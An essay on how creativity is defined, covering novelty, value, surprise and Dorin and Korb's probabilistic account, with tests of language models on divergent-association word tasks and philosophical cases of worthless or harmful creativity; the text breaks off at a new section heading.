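# Defining creativity: novelty, usefulness, expressiveness and constraint, and how to judge machine-generated ideas

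## The standard definition of creativity and what it is meant to settle

Creativity is the ability to make new things, and most accounts require those things to be useful as well. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study it but don't fully agree on what it is. Colin (2017) notes in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* that hardly anyone used the word in English before the 1940s. Research grew quickly after 1950, when the psychologist J. P. Guilford made creativity the subject of his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, and the number of definitions grew too.

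People, processes and products can all be creative. Beyoncé is a creative person, and a songwriter who spends weeks trying out melodies and discarding most of them is going through a creative process. Creative products include paintings and scientific theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) also counts unexpressed ideas. Most definitions start with products, so a person or process counts as creative to the extent that it yields creative ones. The philosopher Bence Nanay, whose view Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* summarises, holds instead that creativity belongs primarily to mental processes. On his view, a mental process is creative when the creator experiences coming upon an idea that she had not thought possible.

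The order matters in practice because a judgment about a product does not carry over to the mind behind it. In a typical laboratory study, participants write down as many unusual ideas as they can, judges score the ideas, and the researchers draw conclusions about how the participants think. Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, calls this a fundamental error because nobody asks the participants whether the ideas seemed creative to them. For machine-generated ideas, the product is the natural place to start because anyone can inspect it. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that product-based definitions appeal to AI researchers because they rely on observable properties.

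### Originality and effectiveness

Most psychologists cite the definition that Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012): "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." They published the article as a "Correction" and credited the idea to a much older paper. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the 2012 article was still the most-cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*.

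In the older paper, from 1953, Morris Stein described the creative work as a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time, as quoted in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*. This definition is looser and more social than the 2012 formula, which leaves out the group, the point in time and the choice between "tenable", "useful" and "satisfying". Stein also separated the product from the experience of making it. A child who repairs a tricycle bell for the first time may go through the same stages as an inventor, even though the only result is a working bell.

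Two years later Frank Barron explained why a second requirement is needed. An answer can be rare because the person giving it is ignorant, deluded or guessing at random, so rarity proves little. Kant had similarly allowed in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense". In the encyclopedia article *Creativity*, Donald MacKinnon's second requirement was that the product be "adaptive to reality", meaning that it solves a problem, fits a situation or reaches some recognisable goal. He added that the solution should be elegant and change the conditions of human life, and that its author should carry it out and communicate it.

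The two-part definition was never the only one, but it covers what most of the others have in common. *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* reports that Sarkar and Chakrabarti reviewed more than 200 definitions and found that the indicators of creativity in them fall into two groups, one related to novelty and the other to value.

### The words for the second half

Scholars have raised few objections to the first half of the definition. The second half is less settled, partly because writers treat words with different meanings as synonyms. *The Language of Creativity* notes that Runco and Jaeger themselves offered "usefulness, fit, or appropriateness" as other names for effectiveness. Other writers use "valuable", "correct", "worthwhile" and "meaningful".

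Something can be effective, useful, appropriate or valuable without being all four. A drug that lowers blood pressure in everyone who takes it is effective, but it is of little use if a cheaper pill does the same with fewer side effects. A skeleton key is effective and useful to a burglar, but the neighbourhood would be better off without it. A black tie is appropriate at a funeral but solves no problem there. A song may be valuable to the people it moves without being useful for anything, unless "useful" is stretched to include moving people, in which case the word is too broad to be informative.

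Some recent studies distinguish usefulness from related terms. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) has human readers and a language model rate texts separately for value, effectiveness and usefulness, and describes value as "the intrinsic merit of the text". *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) puts feasibility and functionality under usefulness, artistry and joy under a "hedonic" heading, and social harmony under a "relational" one. A joke could score zero for usefulness and very well on the other two. Two researchers who both cite the standard definition may therefore be measuring different things, depending on which word they use in their instructions to judges.

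Abraham's solution is to define a creative idea as novel and satisfying, taking the last word from Stein's list. Whatever is useful, valuable or appropriate will also satisfy somebody. Another advantage of the word is that it applies equally to the creator and the audience. But it seems too generous, at least when the creator is the one to be satisfied. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine may be delighted with it, so the definition is still open to Barron's worry about delusion.

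Even with the word fixed, the standard definition leaves out what originality and effectiveness are relative to. Colin points out that originality is always relative to a context (a group or a history) and effectiveness to a norm (somebody's goals or standards). Researchers credited a New Caledonian crow named Betty with creativity for making a tool that got it food, because it had never made that tool before or seen another crow make it. Van Gogh is considered creative in comparison with the whole history of painting, by the standards of present-day critics. As Runco and Jaeger acknowledged, the definition also "does not say anything about who is to judge each" criterion.

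### Boden's third criterion, and the question of new to whom

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote at length about creativity in computers, defined creative ideas as "new, surprising and valuable". The added requirement of surprise excludes obvious next steps, such as a phone with a slightly larger battery than last year's, which is new and useful but surprises no one. The psychologist Jerome Bruner had already spoken of "effective surprise" in 1962. Boden sorted surprises by how an idea relates to a "conceptual space", her term for the elements and rules that fix what people can produce in a domain. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, drew three similar criteria from American patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious.

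Boden acknowledged that the third term, "valuable", was no clearer than it had been for the psychologists. After distinguishing two meanings of "new" and three of "surprising", she added, "I didn't say how many meanings 'valuable' has – and no one could."

Her two meanings of "new" have proved the more durable contribution. An idea has psychological novelty if it is new to the mind that produced it, and historical novelty if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. The usual example is calculus. Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s and kept it largely to himself; Leibniz arrived at his own about ten years later and published first. Only one of them can have been first, but it would be odd to call the other's work uncreative, because he did not know that anyone had preceded him. The same is true of a student who thinks that freedom might be compatible with determinism and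 then learns that philosophers have defended the idea for millennia. Historical novelty implies psychological novelty, since an idea that is new to everyone is new to its author, but the reverse does not hold.

The distinction is less clear for language models. *Creative Priming* (2026) studies only the psychological kind, partly because it considers the two kinds to be merging. As a model absorbs more human knowledge, fewer ideas are new to it but already known to everyone else. This tendency is plausible, but the argument counts everything in the training data as already known to the model, which may be unable to reproduce much of it. *Creative Priming* avoids this difficulty by measuring originality as a response's distance from a reference set of earlier responses. The choice of responses for that set then determines whom an idea has to be new to.

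### Conditions and counterexamples

A strict definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* illustrates this with the word "bachelor". Being human, male and never married are each necessary, because nobody who lacks one of these is a bachelor, and together sufficient, because anyone who meets all three is one.

Read literally, Runco and Jaeger's sentence is only half a definition of this kind, because "requires" introduces necessary conditions. Someone could accept that creativity requires originality and effectiveness and still deny that everything original and effective is creative. In practice, people who use the definition tend to treat the two conditions as jointly sufficient too. The difference affects what a counterexample can refute. A creative thing that lacked effectiveness would refute the claim that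 effectiveness is necessary. Philosophers who think that creativity needs an agent look instead for things that are original and effective but not creative, which would refute only the claim of sufficiency.

Suppose a creative idea is one that has value and that nobody has had before. Whoever was second to invent the calculus fails that test, but almost everyone would still call the work creative. *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* describes the possible replies to such a counterexample using Imre Lakatos's dialogue about polyhedra, in which students keep finding solids that break their theorem. One can drop the definition, repair it, or insist that the awkward case was never a real instance, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Philosophers faced the same choice with knowledge, which many had taken to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier described people who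 had a justified true belief only by luck. Most tried to repair the definition, usually by adding a fourth condition, and some later gave up when it appeared that new counterexamples could always follow. Boden's distinction is a small repair that keeps the requirement of novelty and changes only whom the idea must be new to.

*Criterial Problems* favors abandoning lists of conditions for the view that people classify things by their resemblance to a typical case. Shakespeare is then plainly creative, the child with the tricycle bell somewhat so, and a monkey at a typewriter hardly at all. This fits the way people use the word, but it helps less with a machine's idea, which may closely resemble the typical cases on the page even though it was produced very differently. One would still have to say which resemblances matter, and that would reintroduce criteria.

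### Reporting a usage and choosing a measure

Dictionary definitions report how people use a word. *Modelling Creativity* finds dictionary entries for creativity too short for research and often circular, with creativity explained as "creative power". But dictionaries also record uses that theorists overlook. The *Oxford English Dictionary* includes a sense of "creative" for financial strategies that are ingenious in a misleading way, so ordinary English already allows for dishonest creativity.

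Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, appeal to usage on a larger scale. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's corpus of books and in a corpus of online news, and found that its use in books rose steeply from about 2017. They think this counts against theories that reserve creativity for beings with conscious intentions. The evidence is modest, as they partly concede, because the phrase also appears in sentences denying that any AI is creative, and a count of two-word phrases doesn't distinguish those from sentences that call an AI creative.

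Other definitions are proposals, in which a researcher decides what "creative" will mean in a study so that different people can apply it and get the same answer. Kim and Runco score originality and utility from 0 to 1 each and combine the scores so that a zero on either makes the total zero. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) starts from a definition that requires both novelty and value, and applies it to changes a model proposes to research code. The set-up keeps a change only if it improves on the current baseline, so it has a ready test of usefulness, which almost all other settings lack.

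Colin writes that "a definition is a matter of convention, not of fact". This is true of a definition that proposes how to use a word, but a definition that reports how people use it is false if competent speakers use the word differently, and a counterexample can show that they do. A proposal can't be false in that way, but it can be a bad one. If a study defines creativity as distance from earlier answers and then says that a model is creative, readers will take the word in its ordinary sense. Counterexamples matter here too, because they show how far the study's definition is from that sense. The standard definition is used both as a report and as a proposal, often in the same article.

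### Five cases and an order of decisions

Any definition that is to do both jobs has to give a believable answer about particular things. Five will serve as tests:

- A random string of twenty letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ of them, so a fresh one is almost certainly new in history.
- A good copy of an ordinary umbrella, which keeps the rain off as well as the original did.
- A torture device that fails. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate one that kills its victims at once, before they have suffered much.
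- *La Disparition* (1969), the novel that Georges Perec wrote in French without the letter e.
- A research proposal that a language model has written and nobody has yet tested.

The proposal is an awkward case because any effectiveness it has lies in the future. *Intelligence and Creativity* discusses a similar general objection, that the standard definition captures only creative achievement, which an observer has already recognised, and leaves out the rest of the creative process.

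If novelty alone is enough for creativity, the string of letters is creative. If it is not, a definition has to say what else is needed, and whether the torture device qualifies depends on whether that is usefulness, being good of its kind, or something other than value. Whether something succeeds also depends on the constraints it was supposed to meet, which for Perec were severe and self-imposed, and a novel may have to be judged by its expressiveness where usefulness doesn't apply. A definition also has to say whether it matters how the thing was made, since that could disqualify the model's proposal before anyone reads it. These questions have to be settled before it makes sense to choose a measure for each criterion and a rule for combining them, and to apply both to machine-generated ideas.

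## Testing whether novelty alone is enough

The usual argument for adding a second requirement to the definition of creativity starts from cases like a random string of letters, which is new but hardly creative. Most people who use this argument, known as the original nonsense argument after Kant's phrase, conclude that creativity requires value, but the cases support only a weaker conclusion.

### The original nonsense argument

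Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, quote a short version of the argument from the philosopher Dustin Stokes. With the intermediate conclusion written in, it has four steps:

1. Some nonsense is original.
2. No nonsense is creative.
3. So originality is not sufficient for creativity.
4. So creativity requires value as well.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Flour alone does not make bread, but that doesn't show that bread needs yeast, since flatbread has none. The fourth step needs the further premise that value is the only thing that creative work has and original nonsense lacks. Hills and Bird think imagination is at least as good a candidate for what is missing. Their own definition includes imagination, originality, having many ideas and being motivated to finish them.

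Their argument takes the form of a dilemma. If a piece of nonsense has no content at all, like the string of letters, it plausibly isn't creative. But to imagine is always to imagine something, so Hills and Bird infer that nothing without content can be a product of the imagination. A lack of imagination would then explain why the nonsense isn't creative just as well as a lack of value does. The inference is a little quick, because imagining can have content even when its product has none, as when a composer imagines a sequence of sounds that represents nothing. The reply still works for the random letters, since nobody imagined anything in producing them.

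Suppose the nonsense does have content, as in a story where Tuesday marries a staircase and the couple retire to the number nine. Hills and Bird doubt that such a story is wholly uncreative. People usually reserve "creative" for those who are more creative than average, as they do with "tall", but nearly everyone is creative to some degree. Linguists use the word for the ordinary ability to produce new sentences. The staircase story may therefore be minimally creative, in which case the second premise is false. Hills and Bird distinguish minimal from substantial creativity by the number of ideas and how original and imaginative they are, not by their value.

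Someone who thinks that value is necessary could reply that the story is slightly amusing, so a little creativity goes with a little value. Settling the matter requires cases that are highly imaginative but worthless, such as the failed torture device, and Hills and Bird rest most of their argument against requiring value on such examples. The original nonsense argument does establish its third step, because the string of letters is enough to show that being new does not make a thing creative.

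### Two readings of Kant

Philosophers who give this argument usually credit it to Kant, but it is doubtful that he made it. He was writing about fine art, and thought that nobody could produce a beautiful work by following a rule. It took genius, an inborn talent whose main property is originality. In section 46 of *The Critique of Judgement*, he adds that there can also be original nonsense, so the products of genius "must at the same time be models" for other people to judge by. On the usual reading, genius therefore always yields exemplary work. If genius is roughly what people now call creativity, then creativity includes value.

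Section 50 is hard to reconcile with that reading. There Kant calls taste "the discipline (or corrective) of genius", which "severely clips its wings", and he says that if the two conflict in a work, any sacrifice should be of genius rather than taste. Taste would have little to correct if genius never went wrong. Kant had already allowed in section 48 that a would-be work of art can show genius without taste. Hills and Bird therefore read section 46 as allowing genius to produce originality of every sort, including nonsense. On their reading, its products have to be exemplary only if they are to be fine art, and it is taste that makes them exemplary.

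Neither reading fits everything Kant wrote. Section 46 lists being exemplary as a feature of genius, directly after originality, and the sentence doesn't restrict it to the better products. The usual reading may require that Kant wrote "genius" in section 50 when he meant "spirit", his word for the power that animates the mind, although the section's title mentions taste and genius. Vidmar Jovanović, in *A New Look at Kant's Genius*, avoids that substitution by arguing that genius includes the capacity to develop taste through training. Section 49 supports this, since genius there covers both finding ideas and finding the expression for them. It is less clear why Kant would then speak of sacrificing genius to taste. Clewis (2024), in *Genius, Thick and Thin*, concludes that Kant used two conceptions, one with taste as a part of genius and one with taste as an outside constraint, and that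 keeping both created tensions in the book. This seems the most likely explanation, given that the conflicting passages are only a few pages apart.

Whichever reading is right, Kant's nonsense differs greatly from a random string. It comes from too much imagination: "in lawless freedom, imagination, with all its wealth, produces nothing but nonsense". So it has content, and its fault can't be a lack of imagination. By Hills and Bird's criteria it might even be substantially creative, since the ideas are plentiful and original. People who share Kant's low opinion of it will want some further requirement, but that could be order or intelligibility rather than value.

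Kant's concept of genius is also much narrower than creativity. He denied that Newton had genius because Newton could show other people every step he had taken, whereas Homer could not have explained where his ideas came from. Few people who quote Kant's remark about nonsense would call the *Principia* uncreative.

### Novelty as a change in what is likely

The string of letters is a counterexample to the simplest novelty-only definition, on which anything that has never occurred before is creative. Dorin and Korb (2009) give a much better one in *Improbable Creativity*, where they apply the requirement of novelty to ways of making things, which they call frameworks. A framework is a procedure that involves chance, so its results vary. Their examples include Minimalism in art, quantum electrodynamics and biological evolution. They define creativity as introducing and using a framework that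 is relatively likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks were less likely to produce.

*Creativity Refined* (Dorin and Korb, 2012) later illustrated this with chairs. To use invented figures, suppose that traditional designers put a leg at each corner of a square seat in 95% of their designs, and propose a chair that hangs from the ceiling once in 10,000. If a new school proposes hanging chairs 40% of the time, it is 0.4 / 0.0001 = 4,000 times as likely to produce one, so its introduction was creative. But if hanging chairs had come first, and their designers had proposed four corner legs once in 1,000, the traditional approach would have been the creative one, with a ratio of 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. Neither ratio depends on whether the chairs are comfortable.

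The definition gives plausible answers in several cases. A good copy of an ordinary umbrella does not count as creative, because existing workshops were already likely to make one. Perec's novel without the letter e scores very high when compared with ordinary French prose. If about 15% of letters in French are e's and each letter is treated as independent, a thousand-letter passage has a probability of 0.85¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10⁷¹, of containing none. Perec's rule makes it certain. But Ernest Vincent Wright had published an English novel without the same letter in 1939, and the ratio is far smaller if his method counts as an earlier framework. The result therefore depends heavily on which frameworks are compared. Dorin and Korb accept this and recommend stating them explicitly.

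Creativity also comes in degrees on this account. The less likely the earlier frameworks were to produce the pattern, the greater the creativity. When that probability was zero, the ratio has no finite value. Dorin and Korb call such frameworks highly creative and give the introduction of negative and imaginary numbers as examples. But they can't say which of the two was more creative, because neither has a finite ratio.

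A single product is not enough to judge creativity either. For Dorin and Korb, calling an object creative is shorthand for saying that a creative process produced it. Duchamp's urinal was manufactured in an ordinary way, and if anything about it was creative, it was his use of it as art. A very improbable object is still evidence of a new framework, and their example is a mathematical proof written as a haiku. To judge a language model's research proposal this way, one would ideally sample many proposals from the model and compare them with what researchers were already likely to propose.

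They leave value out because it depends on how people receive a work, often long after its author has finished it. Critics and historians undervalued women's contributions to art and science for centuries, and it would be perverse to conclude that those contributions were less creative. This is a good reason not to require recognised value, but a weaker reason to drop value altogether, since one can say that the neglected works were valuable all along and the critics were wrong.

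### Random letters and the grouping of patterns

A random-letter generator is a harder test than chairs. Each particular string of twenty letters has a probability of about 5 in 10²⁹, and the generator is nonetheless almost certain to produce something unreadable. Suppose, generously, that a trillion of the possible strings can be read as English. Suppose also that people typing English produce an unreadable run of twenty letters once in a million, perhaps when a cat walks over the keyboard, and that all such runs are equally likely. The comparison then depends on what counts as a pattern:

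| Pattern | Random generator | People typing English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular unreadable string | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1,000,000 |
| Any unreadable string | almost 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Any readable string | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Any string of twenty letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each string counts as its own pattern, the generator is unlikely to produce any particular one, so it seems to fail the requirement that the new framework make its patterns probable. ("Relatively high" is ambiguous here, and someone who looked only at the ratio of new to old probability would say the generator meets the requirement.) If all unreadable strings count as one pattern, the generator is almost certain to produce it and a million times as likely to do so as people were before, so whoever built the first generator counts as highly creative. If the pattern is any string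 of twenty letters, the generator is no more likely to produce it than people were.

Dorin and Korb discuss a related objection, that everything is hugely improbable if described finely enough. Where outcomes vary continuously, each exact outcome has a probability of zero and the ratio is undefined. They reply that nobody measures with infinite precision, and that judgments of creativity should be relative to a system of measurement that fits the practices of the culture. This avoids the zero probabilities, but it makes the judgment depend on who groups the patterns. Readers group unreadable strings together because they can't make sense of them, while a cryptographer looking for a hidden message might keep them apart. In a footnote to the 2012 chapter, Dorin and Korb accept that cultural and other values affect the choice of domain and of frameworks. The same seems to be true of the choice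 of patterns, so much of what they removed from the definition comes back when anyone applies it.

Dorin and Korb do have a convincing answer about random typing today. Suppose an army of monkeys hitting keys at random happens to type a new sonnet. They deny that the monkeys are creative, because plenty of existing random procedures had the same minute chance of producing the same poem. A new random generator has a ratio of 1 to an older one in every row of the table. The verdict is right, but the reason is odd, because it implies that random typing is uncreative only because someone has done it before.

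That reply does not apply to a program that invents arbitrary rules. Suppose its first rule makes every third letter a q. A twenty-letter string has six such places, so an ordinary random generator would obey the rule about once in 309 million strings (26⁶), while the program obeys it every time. Its next rule allows only strings that read the same backwards, which the ordinary generator would produce about seven times in 10¹⁵. Each rule introduces a new framework with an enormous ratio, and anyone can see the pattern without an artificial grouping. Yet the strings are as meaningless as before, and a thousand more rules would hardly make the program a creative writer. Dorin and Korb could answer that readers would soon put all of this under "arbitrary rules about letters" and stop finding it new. Readers would do so, but because none of the rules has any point.

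### Racter

Racter, a program from the 1980s, generated English text by filling templates with randomly chosen words. It produced lines such as "Can I skip to my attorney? May I saunter to any solicitor?" Jon Rowe and Derek Partridge, who surveyed AI work on creativity in 1993, reported that readers were impressed at first and then grew bored. Since Racter's text had plenty of novelty, they concluded that novelty alone didn't seem to be enough for creativity.

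Dorin and Korb reply that Racter's output had very little novelty. Randomness adds novelty only within the limits of the templates, and a reader soon exhausts it. They compare the output to "word salad", the confused speech of some people with mental illness, in which further sentences "fall within the expected range of incoherent pattern construction". On this view, readers are right to be bored because the text lacks novelty. Mozart's dice game for composing dance music had a similar limitation but worked better. Its results were pretty because Mozart had left so little to chance.

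This explains well why the thousandth sentence bores people, but it doesn't settle whether the first one lacked anything. Adding randomness at a higher level, such as by having a program vary the templates too, doesn't help much. Rowe and Partridge found that similar dullness then sets in at that level. Dorin and Korb don't dispute this, and point out that their definition is a tool for analysis and doesn't explain how to build creative software. But the explanation of the boredom relies on the word "incoherent". Racter's individual sentences were ones nobody had written before, and they fall within one expected range only if the reader sorts sentences by whether they make sense.

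Dorin and Korb also describe some experimental support in the 2012 chapter. Taras Kowaliw and colleagues built software in which users evolve abstract textures by repeatedly choosing their favourite of sixteen images. The program bred fifteen images in each new set from the user's choices, using small mutations and recombination. It generated the sixteenth in one of three ways: at random, by maximising its statistical distance from the parent image, or by maximising a simplified version of Dorin and Korb's creativity measure. Users rated the version with the creativity measure higher than the random one for the novelty of the final image and the creativity of the suggestions along the way. With the creativity measure, 55% of users said they felt able to control the quality of the images, compared with 40% with distance and 31% with random images.

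Users rated the distance method somewhat below random generation, even for the novelty of its suggestions, which is evidence against equating novelty with distance. The result doesn't show that novelty is enough for creativity, because the measure supplied one image in sixteen and users kept the images they liked at every step.

### A word test with and without relevance

The Divergent Association Task, a widely used psychological test of creativity, rewards only differences in meaning between words. A person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software represents each noun as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − cosine), where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is the average distance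 over the 21 pairs among the first seven valid words. Novelty here means only how different the words are from one another, so a person who gave the same list every week would always get the same score.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave this test to fifteen language models released between 2022 and 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected 500 lists from each model at up to three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. For comparison, they drew 500 lists of nouns at random from WordNet, a lexical database. No model scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. Most models did better when the prompt simply asked them to maximise their score on the test, which suggests that familiarity with the test helps.

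The random lists may have had a small unfair advantage because the prompt told the models to avoid specialised vocabulary, whereas a random draw from WordNet can include obscure nouns. Nakajima and colleagues used a way of representing words that is less sensitive to rarity than the usual one, which should reduce this advantage. They also assumed from the start that random lists are not creative, which limits what the comparison can prove. Someone who believed that creativity is only distance could accept the result and conclude that drawing words at random is more creative than asking GPT-4.5.

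Evidence about people is more useful against that position. Nakajima and colleagues cite a 2018 study by David Heinen and Dan Johnson, in which participants responded to a noun with a verb. Random answers were the most novel and least appropriate, while common answers were the least novel and most appropriate. When participants were asked to be creative, their answers fell in between. Nobody had told them to stay relevant, so they seem to have understood relevance as part of the request.

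The new version of the test, the Conditional Divergent Association Task, explicitly tests for relevance. The model receives a cue word and has to name ten nouns that differ from one another but are all associated with the cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. Nakajima and colleagues used 539 cues. They scored novelty as before and measured appropriateness by how close the words were to the cue, as 100 × (1 + cosine). A model's final score was its average novelty, but this counted only if its average appropriateness was significantly higher than that of random words at the 0.001 level.

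Every model passed by a wide margin at every temperature. Even for the model closest to random at the middle temperature, about nine responses would have been enough to detect the difference. The gate required responses to be more appropriate than random words, so it excluded random words but none of the models. The models' behaviour changed because of the cue, which forced them to find variety within a subject.

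Smaller, faster models generally scored highest, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smallest Llama model. Larger models tended to stay closer to the cue and produce less varied lists, and no model came first on both measures. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions and behave safely makes their answers more predictable, but they didn't test this. Newer models have since replaced all fifteen, so the ranking doesn't apply to current models.

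Some of the trade-off is geometric, because words that are all close to the cue cannot be very far from one another. If seven words each have a cosine of *a* with the cue, the average cosine between them can't be lower than *a*² − (1 − *a*²)/6. With *a* = 0.3, the highest possible novelty score is about 106, and with *a* = 0.5 it is 87.5. Since appropriateness adds nothing to the score once a model has passed the gate, a model can raise its maximum score by choosing words further from the cue. The smaller models' lead may partly reflect this, and it may also reflect a real tendency to range more widely. Their novelty was closer to that of a human comparison group, but the group consisted of eleven people who supplied 99 usable lists, and Nakajima and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

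The gate excludes the random lists that beat every model on distance alone, and it does this without measuring value. "Fragmentation" is relevant to "unity", but it doesn't solve a problem or meet a need. A list of words can therefore be relevant, unlike the random nouns, and still be useless.

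## Choosing what kind of value to require

If creative ideas must be worth something, they have to be more than relevant. Philosophers call this further requirement a value condition, which says that nothing is creative unless it is valuable in some specified way. The kind of value is hard to specify, because a new method of murder can be highly effective and a false theory can teach its author a great deal. Hills and Bird think that creativity requires no value of any kind, and several philosophers have since looked for a kind that their examples don't rule out.

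### Five hard cases

The stock example is a murderer who keeps finding new and ingenious ways to kill people. Psychologists call this dark or malevolent creativity. For real cases, Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, quotes Hills and Bird on Jean-Baptiste Carrier, an official in the French Revolution who reportedly tied men and women together naked, in pairs, and threw them into the Loire. She also cites work on the 9/11 attacks. Livingston, in *Explicating 'creativity'*, recalls that the psychologist Carl Rogers wrote in 1954 of one man who finds a way to relieve pain and another who devises a subtler torture for political prisoners, and said that both seemed creative to him.

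The torture device that kills too quickly, a variation on the rack, is harder to reconcile with a value requirement. The murderer at least gets what he wants, but the torturer's device is bad even for torture.

Brainard's *What is Creativity?* quotes a 1933 interview in which Nikola Tesla said he had become convinced that an image formed in thought must produce a matching image on the retina. He thought that, with the right lighting, one could photograph the retina, project the picture onto a screen and read the person's mind. Thoughts leave no such images. Tesla's thought camera was never built, and the idea led to no important technology.

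In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri published several attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. In its modern form, the postulate is that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line. The attempts all failed because nobody can prove the postulate from Euclid's other axioms. Hills and Bird add that the attempts had no good effect on later mathematics, which slightly understates their value. Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false and looked for a contradiction, and much of what he derived is now standard non-Euclidean geometry.

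Arseny Avraamov was an avant-garde composer who drew sounds directly onto film soundtracks and wrote a symphony for factory sirens. Hills and Bird think it is at best unclear whether his works are good of their kind, since the works were a dead end, but have no doubt that he was creative. This is the weakest of the five cases, because neglect is poor evidence that music is worthless.

### Three arguments for dropping value

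Hills and Bird's main argument is that creative people can make things with no value at all. They consider three kinds of value. A thing has objective value if it is simply good, as a beautiful painting or a true theory may be. It is good of its kind if it meets the standards for things of that kind, whether or not the kind itself is good. It may also be good for the person who made it. The murderer's methods have no objective value, and Hills and Bird think that their ingenuity makes the killings worse. The torture device is not good of its kind. It isn't good for its maker either, because it doesn't give him what he wanted. Even great artists are often dissatisfied with what they make, and Brahms burned many of his compositions.

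A defender of value could reply that failures help other people. John Stuart Mill argued that engaging with false opinions deepens one's understanding of true ones, and scientists often learn by finding out why a plausible hypothesis is wrong. Hills and Bird agree that some false ideas help in this way, but deny that the thought camera does. For the ideas that do help, they use the example of Gottlob Frege, whose attempt to derive arithmetic from logic contained a contradiction that inspired Bertrand Russell. Frege would have been just as creative if he had put the manuscript in a drawer and influenced nobody. This counts against any condition that depends on what other people later do with an idea.

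Hills and Bird next argue that people can recognise creativity without assessing value. Their example is the Britannia Bridge of 1850, which had to carry trains over the Menai Strait in spans wide enough for ships to pass. Stephenson, its engineer, built it from two rectangular tubes of wrought iron, which raised the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. They are right that one can see how creative this was without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or whether Anglesey gained from having a railway, but their description includes the fact that the bridge held. If the tubes had buckled under the first train, many people would have thought less of the idea. So people may still be assessing effectiveness when they call the bridge creative, even if they ignore beauty and public benefit.

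The last argument against requiring value is that the same imagination can produce both good and worthless ideas. William Herschel discovered Uranus and infrared radiation. He also believed that the Moon resembled the English countryside and that people lived on the cool surface of the Sun. It would be odd to explain the discoveries by his creativity and the mistakes by some other trait, since the same powerful imagination produced both. This is convincing as psychology, but a shared source doesn't make the mistakes creative, just as an archer's misses don't count as hits because they come from the same skill. Someone who requires value can say that Herschel's creativity sometimes misfired. Hills and Bird reply that "creative but worthless" would then sound like a contradiction, and it doesn't. This reply appeals to how people describe particular cases, so the objection to requiring value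 depends mostly on the argument from worthless products.

### Imagination or intention in place of value

Hills and Bird treat creativity as a trait of people that requires imagination, originality, fertility in ideas and the motivation to finish them, all working together. On this view, someone who has wonderful ideas only when she lacks the drive to pursue them isn't properly creative. A product is creative if it manifests the trait, whatever its value. They think creativity tends to yield valuable things only when people also have good models to learn from and the judgment to tell good ideas from bad. In *Against creativity* (2018), they go further and argue that greater creativity is often in tension with producing value.

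Brainard objects that some people are creative only once. She imagines Ted, a teenager who spends his free time watching short videos. One day he thinks of an original joke, makes props, gets a sibling to act, posts a funny video and then goes back to watching. The video seems creative, although Ted has no disposition to have ideas or to finish them. Hills and Bird could say that he had the disposition all along but something such as depression masked it, or that he acquired it for an afternoon. Brainard answers that they would have to show this in every such case, and that they have no independent reason to believe it.

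Her objection applies mainly to fertility and motivation, which make much more sense as measures of a person than as tests of a single idea. Without them, a creative idea is one that is new and imaginative. This definition still counts all five hard cases as creative and excludes random letters. But imagination is difficult to detect in a finished product, and Hills and Bird leave open whether imagination is involved when an idea comes to someone unexpectedly.

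The psychologist Robert Weisberg replaces value with intention, defining a creative product as one that is intentionally new. In a passage that Abraham quotes, he argues that judgments of value change over time, so a definition that includes value will class the same work as creative in one period and uncreative in another. Like Dorin and Korb's argument, this counts mainly against relying on recognised value. Intention is also a poor substitute for value. Someone who types twenty random letters to produce a string that nobody has typed before has made something intentionally new, but there seems to be nothing creative about it. Abraham adds that Weisberg needs to clarify whether the intention has to be conscious, since artists often describe the creative process as unconscious. Tchaikovsky, for example, wrote in 1878 that the germ of a composition generally came "suddenly and unexpectedly".

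In *A Metaphysics of Creativity*, Stokes argues that the definition should leave out value because value explains nothing. Telling someone that a carburettor is useful doesn't help her understand what it is or how it works, and telling her that creative things are valuable is no more informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. First, a necessary condition need not explain anything. Every bachelor is a man, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand bachelors. Second, "carburettor" is a neutral word, since a broken carburettor is still a carburettor, whereas "creative" may be more like "progress", which people apply only to changes they think are good. Stokes wants to know what creative processes are like, and value may well not help with that. But someone who has to sort ideas needs a test, which can be accurate without explaining anything.

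### Whether harmful things can be creative

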